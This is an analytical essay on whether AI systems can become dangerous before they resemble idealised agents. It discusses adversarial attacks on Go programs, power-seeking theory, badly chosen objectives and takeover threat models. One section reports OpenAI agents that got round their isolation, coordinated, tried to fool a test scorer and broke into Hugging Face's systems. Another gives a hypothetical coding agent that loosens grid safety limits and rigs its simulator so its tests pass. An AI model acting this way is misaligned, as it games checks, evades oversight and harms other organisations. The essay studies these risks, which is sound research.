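The study provides no evidence that large language models are close to an idealised agent in structure. Hägele and colleagues argue that such models are not optimisers by nature, because almost no possible systems of this general type optimise a fixed objective. The critical post's objection is that almost none of them produce grammatical English either, yet training reliably finds ones that do. One of the paper's authors agreed that nearly every interesting property takes work to train into a system, and said the question was which properties appear first.

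Several commenters repeated the argument that AI systems will become coherent because companies want them to carry out long tasks. The author replied that companies are trying to reduce total error, which puts no particular pressure on how that error divides into bias and variance. Both could be right, since a system can make far fewer errors on long tasks while most of those that remain are inconsistent.

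*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) instead measured whether agents that can solve a task do so every time. Consistency was low for all the models, and the newest ones didn't reliably do better on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models know more ways to attempt a task. Models that reason before answering were generally more reliable, but their reliability improved less than their accuracy. These results suggest that people can't assume a more capable agent will repeat its successes, but they don't show whether variance makes up a growing share of the error.

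Variance and bias cause different problems for somebody who wants to use theory about ideal agents to predict a real system. If the system's errors are mostly variance, a theorist who knows what people trained it to do could predict its average behaviour fairly well, but not when it will fail. If they are mostly bias, its failures may be easy to predict, but only after the theorist has worked out what it is doing instead.

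## Is it capability, rather than closeness to the ideal, that makes an AI system dangerous?

An AI system doesn't have to reason perfectly to do enormous harm. It only has to be better at getting its way than the people who would stop it, and it could be that capable while still making plenty of mistakes. On this view, capability is what makes AI dangerous, and closeness to an idealised agent has little to do with it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

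1. The harm a system can do depends on what it can bring about, compared with what its opponents can prevent.
2. A system can be capable enough to overpower humanity while still being far from an idealised agent.
3. Therefore AI systems could become an existential danger before they come close to the ideal.

The conclusion is only that AI systems could become an existential danger before they come close to being ideal agents. The argument also leaves out motive. A system that could overpower humanity might never try to, and much of the case for expecting it to try comes from theory about ideal agents.

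### Humans and other animals

Humans are the main evidence for the second premise. We have taken over most of the planet's good land and driven many species to extinction, although most of us make the inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox. A chimpanzee might be more consistent than a person, since it has fewer aims to reconcile, but that doesn't stop humans from taking its forest. One commenter in the dispute over the "hot mess" paper compared humanity's position to that of an ant colony. Someone who builds a house next to an anthill needs only a preference about what the land should look like and the ability to act on it, not a single utility function.

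Grace, who argued that agents face some pressure to become coherent, has questioned what made humans so powerful. She compares a Stone Age genius, who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, with an average modern American, who can order drinks from across the ocean. Most of the difference comes from accumulated knowledge and the ability to coordinate in huge numbers. So an AI system slightly cleverer than a person wouldn't automatically have the power over us that we have over chimpanzees. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann working on it.

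This supports the second premise, even though it makes individual intelligence look less important. Human power comes from crowds of people who disagree with each other, and a crowd is even less like an idealised agent than a single person is. AI systems may be well placed to gain power in the same way, because they can read much of what people have written and can run as many copies. Grace guesses that they will be better than humans at both learning from this knowledge and coordinating. But they would still depend on people for things like money, legal rights and positions of authority.

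The comparison with other species has another weakness. Humans displaced them over thousands of years, mostly without a plan, and the animals did not understand what was happening. An AI system would face opponents who can study it and switch off its computers. The human case is good evidence that an agent further from the ideal can dominate one closer to it when the gap in capability is very large, but it doesn't show how large the gap has to be.

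### Go programs with a blind spot

The board game Go provides a more exact example. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary program by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could check what KataGo's neural network would do in any position, but had no access to the numbers inside it.

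Their first adversary trained with about 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and trained another adversary against the protected version. The new adversary won all 1,048 games against that version without search. It still won 95.7% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough search to make KataGo much stronger than any human.

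The new adversary also won more than 97% of games against the original KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring, apparently without KataGo detecting the danger. It was otherwise very bad at Go and lost to amateurs. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

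KataGo learned by playing against itself. An idealised form of this training provably converges on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. We can measure how far KataGo was from that ideal by comparing the adversary's win rate with the best possible win rate against a perfect player. If the players take each colour equally often, and we ignore draws, nobody can win more than half their games against perfect play. The adversary won 97% of its games, which is 47 percentage points above that limit, out of a possible 50. By this measure KataGo was close to the worst possible player, although it could beat any human who played normally.

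More training against the attack didn't remove the weakness. Two years later, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They trained programs on hand-made examples of the dangerous positions, trained them against a series of new adversaries, and changed the design of the neural network. Some of these programs could resist known attacks, but none withstood an adversary newly trained against it. Most of the reliable new attacks were still variations on the ring.

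This is strong evidence that a program can be both superhuman and far from ideal, at least within one game. But it also complicates the first premise, which is about what a system can do against opposition. A much weaker opponent beat KataGo by finding its blind spot, and people might be able to stop a dangerous AI system the same way.

Counting on this would be risky. The adversary had a copy of KataGo to practise on, and KataGo never learned from its defeats. AI companies do have copies of their own systems, so they could look for blind spots before release. But once a system was acting against people in the real world, they might get only one attempt, and the system might notice what they were trying and avoid it.

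### Would a cleverer system have to tidy itself up first?

Another commenter on the "hot mess" dispute argued that a more intelligent agent could permanently disempower a more coherent one without first becoming more coherent itself. Suppose agent A can do ten units of work a day but wastes 60% of that because its aims conflict, while agent B can do three units and wastes 5%. A gets four units of useful work done each day against B's 2.85, which may be enough for A to win despite being less coherent.

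A could try to waste less, but this also takes effort. Suppose an agent wastes 30% of its effort and could reduce this to 20% by spending 20 days making itself more consistent. In a 100-day contest, it would do the equivalent of 70 days' useful work if it started immediately, but only 64 if it made itself more consistent first. The delay would be worthwhile only if the contest lasted more than 160 days.

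The commenter accepted that an agent with unlimited ambitions would have more reason to make this investment early. They also suggested that small gains in intelligence might often make up for large losses of coherence, but admitted they had no evidence for this. The numbers above show only that this is possible. Nobody can measure intelligence or coherence well enough to estimate how much of a gain in one would make up for a given loss of the other.

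### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their computer security skills. The incident helps test the argument because the agents were very capable and made a serious mistake about their own situation. The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. An investigator from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also took part in the investigation.

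OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. They sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 joined the attack. The attack began with agents whose tasks were impossible because of flaws in the test. They were trying to trick the automated scorer into passing them anyway.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to every task. They didn't use this method because they believed the scorer would also check how they had found the answers and would disqualify them. METR understands that OpenAI hadn't included this check, so the answers would have been accepted. The agents spent days trying to get around the supposed check, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked.

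They gained access to some of Hugging Face's internal systems but found nothing that solved their problem. During the period that METR studied, they never found a general way to fool the scorer. They duplicated each other's work, and their attempts to coordinate sometimes ended in conflict. Even so, the investigators thought that the group had reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached. (The investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse the records, so some of their figures are rough.)

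The agents broke into another company's systems even though their performance was clearly far from ideal: they failed to get a prize that was already in their hands. They also didn't behave as if each simply wanted the highest score for itself. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information that would help the others, and METR found that they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

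The incident also doesn't look like the sort of random failure that would produce high error-incoherence. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. These weren't 533 independent decisions, because the agents were reading each other's messages, but their bad behaviour was mostly consistent and directed at a goal.

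The incident is good evidence that imperfect agents can do serious, deliberate harm, but not that they could cause human extinction or take permanent control of the future. The agents were trying to get a passing score and ran on OpenAI's computers. Many of their runs ended on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't determine, and Hugging Face reported cutting off access the next day. An existential danger would have to overcome people all over the world who knew about it and were trying to stop it.

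We also can't treat the incident as an upper limit on what the agents could do. They weren't trying to take control of anything larger, and they put much more effort into deceiving the scorer than into hiding from people. The investigation didn't cover how far they would have gone in other circumstances, the full extent of the damage, or later activity inside OpenAI's own systems. One of the investigators wrote that the incident felt more than halfway from the cheating seen six months earlier to an AI takeover. This view is worth taking seriously because the investigator had read the records, but it is mostly a judgement about how ambitious, cooperative and deceptive the agents had become. A takeover would also require keeping power once people respond, which the incident barely tested.

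### Keeping control

Keeping control may be much harder than breaking into something. A system that wanted to take over permanently would have to get resources, defend them and deal with opponents for years. If it had a 1% chance each day of abandoning its aim, the probability that it would still have the aim after a year would be under 3%. If taking over takes years, inconsistent systems may fail.

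A group can be much more persistent than its members, though. Suppose ten copies of a model share a written plan, and any copy that loses track of it can recover it from the others the next day. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of losing track on a given day, the chance that all ten do so on the same day is $10^{-20}$. The real chance would be much higher, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had a simple version of this safeguard. The agent that set up their main message board passed its research to a later agent, which then coordinated hundreds of others. The project could therefore continue when individual runs ended.

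Another reply is that an AI system would need some coherence to be capable of a takeover. One forum commenter imagined a system that is better than people at nearly every familiar task but can't break a new problem into steps it knows how to solve. It would be very capable by many definitions but hopeless at long projects. Taking control of the world is a new problem, so this system probably couldn't do it. The commenter added that companies are trying to build systems without this limitation.

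This is a good reason to be careful with the second premise. A Go program can be superhuman with almost no consistency outside the game, but a system that takes over the world has to keep directing its actions at the same result for a long time. Its behaviour would be close to an idealised agent's on that one project, but it could still have circular preferences about everything else.

The reply also applies only to lasting control. If a system helped to cause human extinction with an engineered disease, it wouldn't matter whether it kept pursuing the same goal afterwards.

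### Accidents and directed harm

If a system's failures are random, they may resemble industrial accidents, as Hägele and colleagues predicted. People are fairly good at limiting accidents. Suppose a power station has three independent safeguards, each out of action 1% of the time. An accident that can only happen when all three are down will get through one time in a million. A system that is trying to cause damage can look for the moment when the safeguards are down, or disable them one at a time. Unlike an accident, it can also respond to the people who try to repair the damage.

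Random failures by very powerful systems could kill a lot of people, especially if they involved diseases or weapons. But it's hard to see how such failures would reach everyone or prevent the survivors from recovering. So the consistency of a system's errors matters for existential danger, even if the system is nowhere near ideal.

Still, directing harm takes much less than being an idealised agent. A burglar can search a street for an unlocked door without consistent preferences about everything in the houses. The Hugging Face agents kept looking for ways around obstacles for days, even though they were badly wrong about the most important obstacle.

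### Corporations

Grace has also applied the usual argument for existential danger from AI to corporations. Corporations pursue goals that differ from what is good for humanity, and they can do things far beyond any individual's ability. If the argument worked for anything with these features, we should expect corporations to take the future out of human control. But most people think corporations cause real problems and can be kept in check.

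Corporations may not have taken over because they aren't coherent enough, aren't clever enough, or are restrained by the humans inside them. Grace argues that the argument about AI must then include whichever of these makes the difference. If it is coherence, the second premise is doubtful, because corporations would be highly capable but safe due to their lack of coherence.

The humans inside companies seem to be a better explanation. Employees have interests of their own, and they can refuse an order, resign or tell a journalist. If a company asked 500 employees to break into another company, at least one of them would very likely tell somebody. People who replied to Grace pointed out that copies of an AI system might not restrain each other in this way. The Hugging Face agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their tasks, but nearly all of those on the message board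 joined it.

Governments are a more worrying comparison than corporations. The people in them pursue conflicting goals, yet several governments have enough nuclear weapons to kill hundreds of millions of people. We have avoided nuclear war so far partly because the people in these governments don't want one and because other governments can retaliate. This suggests that it is right to compare a system with whatever would stop it, as the first premise does, and that incoherence alone is poor protection.

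Grace's doubts about motive are harder to answer. An AI system might usually push towards some result without taking every opportunity to bring it about. It could plan and forecast like somebody trying to make a supermarket profitable, and never consider seizing the world's resources to do it. She also argues that trying to take over the universe isn't the best way to achieve most human goals, because it would take enormous resources and be extremely difficult. An expected utility maximiser is more alarming because, for many utility functions, it has some use for every resource it can get.

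### Does power-seeking require an ideal agent?

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives a formal version of the claim that power is useful for most goals. He considers an agent that is choosing between situations. In each situation the agent can bring about certain lotteries over final outcomes. Let $\mathcal L(A)$ be the set of lotteries available in situation $A$. In the simplest case, $A$ gives more power than $B$ if

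$$\mathcal L(B)\subset\mathcal L(A)$$

which means that the agent could do everything in $A$ that it could do in $B$, and something else besides.

Tarsney assumes that the agent is an expected utility maximiser with a random utility function, in which no outcome is more likely than any other to be valuable. He proves that this agent is more likely to choose $A$ than $B$. The additional options can't make it worse off, and with some utility functions they make it better off. If $A$ extends the agent's options in every direction, as more money or computing power might, the agent will almost certainly choose $A$.

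In practice, gaining one kind of power usually means giving up another. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent could be in either of two situations. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the others with a probability of 1/3 each. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that assigns a utility of 1 to three outcomes and 0 to the fourth does better in the first situation, where it can get an expected utility of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that assigns 1 to a single outcome and 0 to the rest does better in the second, where it can get 1/2 instead of 1/3. So we can't say which situation gives more power without knowing something about the agent's goals.

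The theory is therefore most useful for predicting agents that have a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent with that much power can bring about almost any outcome, so it needn't choose between kinds of power. If AI systems have to coexist with many rivals and can never become that powerful, Tarsney thinks the theory may be of relatively little use in predicting what they will do.

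His proofs assume that the agent maximises expected utility, which he calls a substantive assumption. He is also sceptical of the argument that optimisation will turn every advanced agent into an expected utility maximiser. But an agent that only roughly maximises expected utility would often make the same choice. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly absolute power is worth 0.95 to the agent and its present position is worth 0.3. As long as it misjudges each by less than 0.325, it will still prefer power. If the two were worth 0.55 and 0.5, errors of only 0.03 could reverse its choice. The conclusion is therefore most robust to imperfect reasoning when the agent has the most power to gain.

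Imperfect reasoning can also make an agent more dangerous. Suppose an attempt to take power has a 20% chance of succeeding, and failure is worth 0 to the agent. The attempt is then worth $0.2\times0.95=0.19$, so an ideal agent would keep its present position. An agent that wrongly thought it had a 50% chance would value the attempt at 0.475 and go ahead. It would probably fail, but the attempt could still do people a great deal of harm.

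All of this assumes that the agent compares options by their outcomes. In a forum debate about power-seeking, one commenter imagined a programming agent that understands that taking over the world would make it more certain to finish its software. This doesn't motivate the agent, because its training has shaped it to write code, not to maximise the probability that the code exists. The commenter was replying to the argument that even if people build a powerful system that doesn't seek power, somebody else could build a more powerful one that does. That may be true, but it is a claim about what people will build, and the first system could still be very capable without seeking power. Tarsney similarly allows that an agent might have an aversion to power-seeking itself, in which case no result of this kind could be certain.

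### Does a badly chosen objective require an ideal agent?

A system could also cause a catastrophe because its designers gave it the wrong objective. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies objectives that score a system only on outcomes, and attributes the danger to extraordinary competence. A humanoid robot with an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximised an arbitrary score could rearrange the world into something we wouldn't recognise.

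One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. Its objective rewards it for few power cuts and for passing tests in a simulator. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes, leaving the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout.

They also ask how much information an objective must contain about what people really want in order to be safe. In a simple version of their theorem, each outcome is safe with probability $q$, and the agent can reach any given outcome with probability $p$. If the agent is to end up with a safe outcome at least a fraction $v$ of the time, its objective must contain at least

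$$\frac1p\left[v\log_2\frac vq+(1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-q}\right]$$

bits of information about people's preferences. The expression in brackets grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The factor $1/p$ is there because the agent needs alternatives when it can't reach the first safe outcome it knows about.

Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, the agent can reach one in a million, and we want a safe outcome at least half the time. By the formula, designers would need to supply about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which they could easily do. But Marklund and colleagues think safe outcomes may be much harder to identify, and that specifying a single one might take terabytes. At a terabyte each, with the other numbers unchanged, designers would need to supply about half a million terabytes.

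The theorem's practical importance therefore depends on how rare safe outcomes are. The theorem also assumes that the agent learns nothing about other outcomes when it finds out whether one is good. A second version lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between groups. Real systems can probably generalise better than this. Grace points out that programs that learn to draw faces from examples hardly ever leave out the nose, although a child drawing from memory might. Human preferences are more complicated than faces, but the comparison gives reason to doubt the largest estimates.

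The agent in this theorem is ideal in one important respect because it knows exactly how its environment works and always finds the best possible plan for its objective. Marklund and colleagues also consider an agent that pursues its objective with limited strength. They call this strength optimisation pressure, $\lambda$. The agent starts with a harmless mixture of plans and multiplies the weight of each by $e^{\lambda r}$, where $r$ is the reward it expects from the plan. With $\lambda=0$ it ignores its objective, and as $\lambda$ grows it comes closer to always choosing the best-scoring plan. They prove that, under a mild condition, some objective and some limited level of pressure give people a better result than the harmless mixture, even if the objective contains very little information.

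Under their formula, an agent can be extremely dangerous without being an exact maximiser. Suppose there are a million harmless plans that each earn 0.5 and one catastrophic plan that earns 1, all with the same starting weight. With $\lambda=10$, the agent chooses the catastrophic plan about 0.015% of the time. With $\lambda=20$ it does so 2% of the time, and with $\lambda=30$ about 77% of the time. Its designers might therefore see very little wrong with it until shortly before it becomes extremely dangerous.

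## Which is likely to come first, dangerous capability or near-ideal agents?

An AI system can be dangerous while still far from an idealised agent, so near-ideal agents might arrive before the danger, after it or never. People could use the theory for very different things in each case.

If near-ideal agents come first, people will have systems that behave much as the theory describes but can't yet do irreversible harm. They could test the theory's predictions on these systems, measure the errors, and work out corrections, as physicists have for real gases. This order is the best one for predicting what AI systems will do, as long as enough of the theory is finished by then.

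If AI systems become dangerous before they come close to ideal agents, people will have to get through a period in which the theory doesn't fit the systems that threaten them. They may well manage it, because systems that could cause a catastrophe might not do so soon, or at all. But during that period people would have to rely on something else, such as restrictions on what the systems may do, or luck. Suppose the period lasts ten years, with a 2% chance each year that people permanently lose control. The chance that they are still in control at the end, and so could use the theory, is 82%. If the yearly chance is 20%, it falls to 11%.

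The theory might be especially valuable after such a gap, because AI systems would by then be more capable than the ones people had controlled with cruder methods. Systems that had stayed on our side could also use it to design successors they could trust, a problem MIRI's agenda included. The theory wouldn't help us if a hostile system had already taken control, though that system might find it useful.

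The remaining possibility is that ordinary AI development never produces near-ideal agents. Researchers then could not predict real systems by assuming that they behave like ideal ones. They could only put the theory of ideal agents to less demanding uses, or deliberately build a system that follows it.

### How far away is the theoretical limit?

Genewein and colleagues place AI systems on a single scale of intelligence. They define human-level AI as doing about as well as the median person on most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence, much further along the scale, would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and would be perhaps ten times faster. AIXI is at the end of the scale, and real systems can only approach it from below.

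A superintelligence of this kind would surely be an existential danger if it were hostile, so the danger can't begin much later than its arrival. But it would still fall well short of AIXI. Genewein and colleagues point out, for instance, that it couldn't play provably perfect chess, because the search would be too large. If "near-ideal" means close to AIXI in performance across all computable tasks, danger will almost certainly come first. The order is much less certain if it means close in behaviour or structure.

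Their figures for computing power show that brute force would help little. They estimate that hardware improves by a factor of 1.5 a year, investment in it grows by a factor of 2.5, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 3. Multiplying these gives about 11, which they round down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". Over ten years, that would be a factor of $10^{10}$.

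AIXI*tl*, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, takes a time of the order of $t\cdot2^{l}$ to consider programs of up to $l$ bits. With $10^{10}$ times as much computation, it could consider programs that are longer by

$$\log_2 10^{10}\approx 33\text{ bits}$$

or about four characters of text. Even this is generous, because better algorithms don't speed up an algorithm that stays the same. With only the growth in hardware and investment, the gain would be 19 bits.

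Companies mostly make AI more capable in other ways. Genewein and colleagues emphasise built-in assumptions that narrow the search, such as a chess engine's learned estimate of which moves are worth considering. These assumptions let a system learn from much less data, but they usually limit how good it can become. So the same assumptions that make a system dangerous sooner might also prevent it from ever getting near the ideal.

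On the other hand, there are theoretical reasons to think that current methods lead towards AIXI. Genewein and colleagues cite work showing that AIXI's predictor could in principle do most of what AIXI does, and that training a large network to predict data could in principle approach Solomonoff's ideal. Developers would then have to add planning to get an agent. Genewein and colleagues call these arguments neither complete nor conclusive.

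Even if the arguments are right, a model could become a near-ideal predictor while its choices stayed about as muddled as those of the people it learned to predict.

### Four routes beyond human level

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, which developers could follow at the same time. They don't discuss what each would do to an agent's coherence, but their descriptions suggest the following:

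| Route | Where the extra capability comes from | Probable effect on closeness to the ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | More computing power, bigger models and more data | Better performance, but more coherence only where training rewards it |
| New kinds of AI | Different designs or ways of training | Could go either way |
| Groups of agents | Many copies or specialists working together | Perhaps none in the individual agents |
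| Recursive self-improvement | AI systems that help to build better AI systems | Depends on what the developers or systems try to improve |

Groups of agents are the clearest way for dangerous capability to come before near-ideal agents. Even if individual AI systems never get much cleverer than people, a large enough group of them could be superhuman without any member being closer to an idealised agent. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of AI systems people can run might grow 25-fold a year, which would turn a thousand copies into more than 15 million in three years.

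The group might be more coherent than a human organisation, because its members could be copies of one system and exchange information very quickly. An AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee. Genewein and colleagues also think such groups could have goals distinct from those of their members. If so, theory about ideal agents could fit the group better than it fits any single agent. But good coordination isn't automatic, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face kept duplicating each other's work.

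New kinds of AI are the best hope for people who want real systems to resemble the ideal in structure. A system that keeps an explicit model of the world and uses it to search for plans would be more like AIXI than a language model is. Dewey's remaining hope for agent foundations rested partly on a shift to a new kind of AI. But Genewein and colleagues think such shifts are nearly impossible to predict, and expect them mainly if extending current methods stops yielding progress.

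They also list seven things that could slow progress down:

- Developers may run out of good training data.
- The money, energy and chips they need may grow too fast to sustain.
- Neural networks may turn out to be insufficient.
- Research may get harder as the easy discoveries run out.
- Systems trained on human concepts may be unable to form new ones.
- People may not be able to evaluate superhuman systems well enough to keep improving them.
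- Governments or companies may slow down on purpose.

Genewein and colleagues regard how much each obstacle matters as an open question. Most of these obstacles would give theorists more time, since a shortage of electricity for training doesn't stop mathematicians from proving theorems. They would do less to change whether dangerous capability or near-ideal agents come first, because they would tend to delay both. Poor evaluation may be an exception, because it is much easier to check whether a program passes its tests than whether a system's preferences are consistent across everything it might do. If developers can only improve what they can score, capability on testable tasks could get far ahead of general coherence.

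### Could self-improvement bring near-ideal agents early?

An AI system that could redesign itself might remove its own inconsistencies much faster than ordinary training would. This possibility is one of Yudkowsky's two reasons for expecting powerful agents to be highly optimised.

Genewein and colleagues distinguish three kinds of recursive self-improvement by analogy with evolution. In genetic self-improvement, AI systems write better code or design better chips for the next generation. In memetic self-improvement, they produce knowledge that later systems can use, such as proofs, software tools and training data. In cooperative self-improvement, they specialise and divide up the work, which frees resources for more systems and further specialisation.

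Knowledge and cooperation made humans powerful without making us much more coherent, and they could do the same for AI systems. Only genetic self-improvement would directly change how a system works inside, and even then the new design would not necessarily be closer to an idealised agent.

Self-improvement also has an ideal version, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that modifies itself in provably optimal ways. However, it needs complete knowledge of itself, and Gödel's incompleteness theorems limit what it can prove. Real developers, and probably any AI systems that take over from them, have to use tests instead of proofs, and will keep a change if it raises the scores. As with ordinary training, testing won't necessarily remove inconsistencies that never affect a score.

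It could also favour systems that cheat. Genewein and colleagues argue that strong optimisation can quickly exhaust a flawed test, and that groups of agents tend to find behaviour that the test's designers didn't anticipate. The attack on Hugging Face is one of their examples.

Self-improvement may also start too late for near-ideal agents to come first. A system that could turn itself into a near-ideal agent without help would have to be extremely good at AI research, and probably at much else, so it might well be dangerous before it started. In that case, self-improvement would only shorten the time between dangerous capability and near-ideal agency.

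AI systems that were superhuman at designing AI but mediocre at most other things might, however, help people develop much more coherent agents before anything became dangerous. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making AI training more efficient, from the broad capabilities that matter to the rest of the economy. They think it more likely that, in the near term, progress will accelerate only in the narrow ones. But somebody would have to be trying to make agents more coherent. The narrow acceleration the paper describes would be concentrated in tasks with results that are easy to verify, such as programming and mathematics.

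### How much of AI research does AI already do?

AI companies themselves publish the most detailed figures on this. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's own software as of May 2026, and a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

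The company also gives every new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. This is a large improvement, on a task where someone had already set the goal and how to score it.

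Claude is weaker at choosing what to do. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked it for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared Claude's suggestion with the researcher's. It preferred the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 51% of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview 64% of the time. But Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher had done badly, so the result doesn't mean Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic says large gaps remain in Claude's ability to choose goals.

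In a poll of 130 research staff in March 2026, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers an earlier Anthropic report and models no more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, also notes that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. But METR warns that AI research could speed up a great deal before AI systems can do all of it, so it would be a mistake to wait for full automation before worrying.

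OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%. The growth shows that OpenAI came to consider AI coding worth much more of its computing power, but it doesn't show how much faster its research was going.

All of these measure performance on research tasks. They are some evidence about how soon dangerous capability might arrive, but almost none about whether the systems are becoming more coherent.

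### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

AI that speeds up AI research won't necessarily cause an explosion of progress, because each further improvement may be harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. In a simple form, their condition is

$$r\times s\times c>1$$

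Here $r$ is how much faster algorithms improve as research effort grows, $s$ is how much a gain in AI capability adds to research effort, and $c$ is how much an improvement in algorithms adds to capability. Capability is measured in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

They set $r$ at about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been roughly tripling every year. They estimate $c$ at about 6.5, so tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the index. The condition then requires $s$ to be above $1/6.5$, or about 0.15, which means each additional point must raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

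To estimate the actual value, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that the older model gave researchers no overall benefit and take the fourfold gain from Anthropic's poll at face value. This gives

$$s=\frac{\ln 4}{16}\approx0.09$$

The product is then about 0.56, well below the threshold of 1. To reach that threshold over those 16 points, AI would have needed to make researchers nearly twelve times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true product may be even lower.

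They emphasise that this is a rough calculation with very uncertain inputs, and an average can hide a recent rise. If productivity doubled over the first 12 of those points and again over the last 4, the average would still be 9% a point, but the latest figure would be 17%, above the threshold. They believe the effect has in fact been growing.

It might also stop growing. Researchers need both ideas and computing power for experiments, and better algorithms may need larger training runs to show their benefits. Local opposition to data centres is another obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

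The calculation is decent evidence that self-improvement wasn't yet sustaining itself, but it gives little reason to think that dangerous AI is far off. People are still adding researchers and computing power, so AI can become dangerous without self-sustaining acceleration.

### Fast and slow forecasts

Anthropic reports that the length of the tasks AI systems can do has been doubling roughly every four months. Its Claude Opus 4.6 completed software tasks that take people 12 hours. If the trend holds from early 2026, systems would be able to do tasks that take people 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, around the middle of 2027. Anthropic says that systems could do tasks that take a person weeks that year.

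In May 2026, Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be powerful enough to "autonomously build its own successor". Cunningham and colleagues compare this with an August 2025 survey on whether the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median probability was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records.

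These forecasts conflict less than they seem to. A system might be able to build its successor without tripling the speed of progress, for instance if progress still had to wait for experiments. The survey is also more than a year old, and the forecasters hadn't seen most of the evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI have since published.

Genewein and colleagues think human-level AI might arrive within ten years, but also that the current approach might reach its limits by the end of this decade. Anthropic considers the possibility that the trend will stall, but thinks this unlikely because it hasn't yet seen any of its measures level off.

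None of these forecasts is about coherent preferences or internal structure, so we can't use them directly to work out whether dangerous capability or near-ideal agents will come first. The trend towards longer tasks is the most relevant, because long tasks require coherence within a project. If Anthropic is right, that kind of coherence may arrive at about the same time as dangerous capability, but coherence across all of a system's choices could still come much later.

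If AI systems can build their own successors by 2028, as the fast forecasts predict, people have very little time to finish the theory, whether dangerous capability or near-ideal agents come first.

### Why MIRI moved away, and who continues

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* recorded in September 2024 that MIRI had moved away from agent foundations because it doubted that significant results would come in time. Someone could share that doubt and still believe that the theory would be very useful if people had it.

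*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* found only two papers on "safety by design" among 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. This category includes formal proofs of how a system will behave. The report warned that such work might progress slowly without support from governments, philanthropists or universities, because companies had little incentive to do it. The count excludes unpublished research and is now two years old.

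The work has continued elsewhere. Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg, who developed much of the theory around AIXI, co-wrote *From AGI to ASI* with other researchers at Google DeepMind. In its research agenda, they call for theory that would apply to superintelligence whatever kind of AI it was built from. Levine is trying to recruit mathematicians with no experience of AI safety, and points them to a public collection of open problems, research agendas and unpublished manuscripts.

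But even some people who work on the theory don't expect it to be ready in time. Genewein and colleagues write that developers may build superintelligence before the theoretical foundations are fully unified. Levine suggests that until there is a sound science of AI, the safest course may be not to build superhuman systems at all, and notes that a member of the British House of Commons has introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Such a ban could delay the danger long enough for the theory to come first.

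### Can AI systems finish the theory?

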